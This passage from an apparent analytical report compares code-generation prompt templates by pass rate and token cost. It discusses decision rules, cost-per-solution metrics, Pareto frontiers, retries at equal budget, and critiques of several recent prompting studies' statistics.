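| $1.00 | 0.7 points | 90% | 68% |
| $10.00 | 0.07 points | 93% | 80% |

The third column treats every size of difference as equally plausible beforehand. The last column uses the sceptical assumption from the earlier Bayesian analysis, under which B's expected lead is only 1.5 points and an extra solved problem costs nearly 50 cents. That assumption is better if B was picked as the best of several templates. Both columns treat the token costs as known exactly.

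If a programmer has to notice and repair each failure, a minute or two of that work costs more than a dollar, so choosing B at a p-value of 0.19 is rational even on the sceptical assumption. A is the better choice for throwaway drafts that nobody will repair, and would be even if B's lead were highly significant.

A wide margin can lose more money than the cheaper template saves. If each failure costs a user a dollar, treating templates within 3 points as comparable means accepting an expected loss of up to 3 cents per problem to save 0.7 cents. The 3-point margin makes sense only if a failure costs less than about 23 cents. At a dollar per failure, the break-even margin is 0.7 points. It would take about 16,000 problems to show that A is within 0.7 points of B when they are truly equal, far more than any common code benchmark has.

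The tie-break rule is still sound after a non-inferiority test whose margin reflects the cost of failure, and it then usually agrees with the expected-value rule. It is also a reasonable default when the templates differ enormously in cost and failures cost little. Researchers who publish a comparison don't know what failures cost their readers, so they do best to report the differences in both pass rate and token cost, with intervals, and leave the choice to readers.

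The expected-value rule suits someone who must pick a template now but can change it later. Uncertainty deserves more weight when a change is expensive. Dakin and Wordsworth describe a steroid for children with glue ear that looked cost-effective by one measure, although the chance that it helped was at most 65%. They suggest that it might be right to use such a drug only in further research, partly because licensing a drug and later withdrawing it has its own costs. Replacing a template is usually much easier. More evidence is also cheap if more problems are available, since running both templates on another 1,000 would take 1.5 million output tokens, or $15 at the assumed price.

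### Cost per solved problem and other ratios

Evaluators often prefer a single score that combines accuracy and cost. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines one as the expected cost of a correct solution. If one attempt costs C and succeeds with probability R, it takes 1/R independent attempts on average to succeed, so

$$\text{cost of pass}=\frac{C}{R}$$

For a problem that the model can never solve, the figure is infinite.

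Dividing the benchmark totals in the same way gives 501 tokens per solved problem for A and 1,307 for B. These averages make A look 2.6 times as good, but they hide the 16,400 extra tokens B uses for each extra problem it solves. Whether one more solution is worth that many tokens doesn't depend on how few A used for its 131 solutions. The formula also assumes that someone can recognize a correct program and stop there, which is true for a user with good tests but not for many others.

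Accuracy per token is an even worse guide. *CangjieBench* (2026) tests models on Cangjie, a programming language with little public code, and plots pass@1 per 1,000 input tokens. By this measure, the best method for the model Kimi-K2 was a bare request, which solved only 15% to 17% of the tasks. The paper acknowledges that a method that doubles accuracy but uses ten times the tokens loses on this measure. In the running example, A scores 200 points per 1,000 output tokens and B scores 76. A template that solved 20% of the problems with 50 tokens each would score 400 and beat both.

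A safer summary discards only dominated templates. A template is dominated if another is at least as accurate and at least as cheap, and better on one of the two. The remaining templates form the Pareto frontier, and users choose among them according to how much a solved problem is worth to them. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) applies this idea to eight models working as coding agents on SWE-bench. Kimi-K2 cost the most and solved the fewest tasks, so every other model dominated it, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 combined strong accuracy with low cost.

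Noise in the pass rates makes the frontier uncertain. Templates A and B are both on it because B solved more problems and A cost less, but if B's lead is due to luck, only A belongs there. A paired bootstrap can show how often each template stays on the frontier when the problems are resampled.

### Giving both templates the same budget

Two answers from A use 300 fewer tokens in total than one answer from B. If the user has a reliable test suite to pick the correct answer, the relevant score for A is pass@2. Its gain over pass@1 can be estimated as half the rate at which two runs of A disagree, meaning that one passes and the other fails. If A solves a problem with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and a second attempt raises the chance of at least one success by p(1 − p).

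If the 11.5% disagreement rate from *WatchPoint* applies here, a retry adds 5.8 points and brings A to 85.6%, slightly above B's 84.1% without one. A would average about 480 tokens per problem, because it needs the second attempt only when the first fails. For a user with good tests, A with one retry is therefore a better choice than a single answer from B. This depends on the *WatchPoint* rate holding, and a retry doesn't help a model that repeats the same mistake. A retry would also bring B to about 90%, at an average of roughly 1,270 tokens.

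Without tests, the user has to pick one of the programs in some other way, and a random pick would leave A at 79.9%.

*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses among several programs without calling the model again. It automatically generates a wide range of inputs, runs all the programs on them, groups the programs that behave alike, and returns the most central program of the largest group. The method improved the results of all four models tested and used about 4% of the input tokens of earlier selection methods. Selection uses computing time instead of tokens, and it fails when most of the programs share the same error.

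In a fair comparison at an equal token budget, the template that uses fewer tokens gets extra attempts, and researchers choose among them with the method the user will have. Researchers who compare one plain answer with an elaborate strategy that calls the model five times have changed both the prompt and the budget, so they can't tell which change produced the gain.

### Six strategies on small models

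Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Evaluating the Environmental Impact of using SLMs and Prompt Engineering*, provide some of the fullest cost data for code prompts. They ran six strategies on HumanEval+ and on 150 problems from MBPP+, a set of short Python exercises, and measured tokens and energy. The averages cover eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. The second machine had different hardware:

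| Strategy | Pass@1 | Tokens per problem | Energy, relative to direct | Pass@1 on the second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 61.8% | 878 | 1.0 | 60.5% |
| Step by step | 63.9% | 707 | 1.1 | 64.1% |
| Program-of-thought (reason, then check syntax) | 59.3% | 1,858 | 2.8 | 59.4% |
| ReAct (repeated reasoning and syntax checks) | 59.6% | 5,889 | 4.2 | 58.1% |
| Least-to-most (split into sub-problems) | 57.9% | 5,006 | 5.0 | 54.9% |
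| Self-consistency (vote among five answers) | 65.8% | 3,530 | 5.3 | 63.7% |

Program-of-thought, ReAct and least-to-most all used more tokens than the direct request and solved fewer problems on both machines. Al Mamun and Uddin call the accuracy of least-to-most and ReAct comparable to or worse than that of the direct request, but they did not test the differences. A user can choose the direct request without such a test, because only evidence of a gain would justify using six times as many tokens, and the data contain none.

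Self-consistency is harder to judge because it scored highest on the first machine. There it gained 1.8 points over step-by-step prompting but used 2,823 more tokens per problem, or about 156,000 tokens per extra problem solved. On the second machine, it scored 0.4 points lower than step-by-step prompting, so the gain may not be real, possibly because two correct programs rarely match word for word, which makes voting less useful for code than for short answers.

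Step-by-step prompting beat the direct request on both machines, by 2.1 and 3.7 points. We can't tell from the averages whether the 2.1-point lead is significant. With 13% of the results discordant, as in the running example, the standard error would be about 0.7 points if the eight models' results were independent, and 2.0 points if all the models passed and failed the same problems.

Surprisingly, step-by-step prompting used 19% fewer tokens. Al Mamun and Uddin attribute this to DSPy, the software that built their prompts, because its step-by-step template has a separate field for reasoning. They say that without this field, models trained to reason put their reasoning into the answer and write more. Models not trained to reason used more tokens with step-by-step prompting, as expected.

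They based this account on four models, two of which they had excluded from the averages. The energy data also fit it poorly, because step-by-step prompting used 8% more energy, and generating a token generally takes more energy than reading one. The direct request's extra tokens may therefore have been mostly input, as another passage of the paper suggests. If so, step-by-step prompting would save much less than 19% in money, and might cost more.

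The frontier depends on whether templates are compared by tokens, energy or carbon emissions. On the first machine, step-by-step prompting dominates the direct request when compared by tokens, but both are on the frontier when compared by energy. Using carbon emissions can change the comparison again, since the second machine used about twice as much energy per answer on MBPP+ but emitted 78% less carbon dioxide because its electricity grid was cleaner.

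### Claims of equal accuracy at lower cost

Older studies show that a large token saving can easily depend on the choice of comparison. *Selection of Prompt Engineering Techniques for Code Generation through Predicting Code Complexity* (Wang, Daghighfarsoodeh and Pham, 2024) describes PET-Select, a small model trained to choose one of nine prompting techniques for each problem, and reports up to 1.9% higher accuracy with up to 74.8% fewer tokens. Both figures come from GPT-4o on HumanEval, where PET-Select solved 85.4% of problems with 300 tokens each. The most accurate single technique, step-by-step prompting with examples, solved 83.5% with 1,191 tokens each.

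The 1.9-point gain is three problems out of 164, too few to be significant under the exact test, and the study reports no significance test. A fixed template achieves nearly all of PET-Select's token saving. The prompt that adds "Let's generate the code step by step" without examples solved 83.0%, one problem fewer than the version with examples, and used 308 tokens. PET-Select used only 3% fewer tokens than that template. On MBPP, where PET-Select mostly matched a token-heavy technique that repeatedly repairs its own code, it saved 13% of tokens with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 6% with GPT-4o.

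Wang, Sun and colleagues ran a Wilcoxon test on one of their accuracy comparisons. On o1-mini, a plain prompt solved 93.9% of HumanEval and a prompt with a chain of reasoning solved 94.1%, averaged over three runs. The p-value was above 0.10, and they concluded that the added reasoning was unnecessary. A p-value doesn't support that conclusion, but an interval might. Under the noise assumptions used earlier, the 90% interval for the difference between scores this close to 100% would run from about −2 to +2.5 points, which is narrow enough to treat the prompts as equivalent within 3 points.

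The methods in Wang, Sun and colleagues' study that use more tokens run the code and use the results to repair it. AgentCoder raised GPT-4o from 90.4% to 96.3% for 246 extra tokens per problem, or about 4,200 per extra problem solved. LDB raised o1-mini from 93.9% to 96.3% for about 2,900 extra tokens per problem, or roughly 120,000 per extra problem solved. The researchers did not test either gain. At the assumed price, each extra problem solved costs about 4 cents with AgentCoder and $1.20 with LDB, so for a user who loses a dollar on each failure, only AgentCoder's gain is worth the money.

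Data on newer models suggest that extra instructions often use more tokens without a clear gain. Weinberger and Hozez found that a single instruction can multiply the number of reasoning tokens a coding agent uses. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on writing whole applications for 38 projects. The model passed 41.8% of the tests on average with a plain prompt and 41.2% when it wrote a plan first. One round of self-repair lowered the score to 37.7%.

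Pan, Zhang and colleagues did not test these differences. Paraphrasing the requirements had a much larger effect, raising the plain prompt's score from 41.8% to 49.2%. A gap of 0.6 points between one plain prompt and one planning prompt is therefore weak evidence about planning in general. The paper gives costs for each model, from $0.15 to $16.63 per benchmark run, but not for each strategy, so a reader can't calculate what the plan cost. For a team that already uses the plain prompt, the result gives no reason to start paying for a plan. A team that already uses a plan would need a non-inferiority test before dropping it, and 38 projects are too few for a test with a useful margin.
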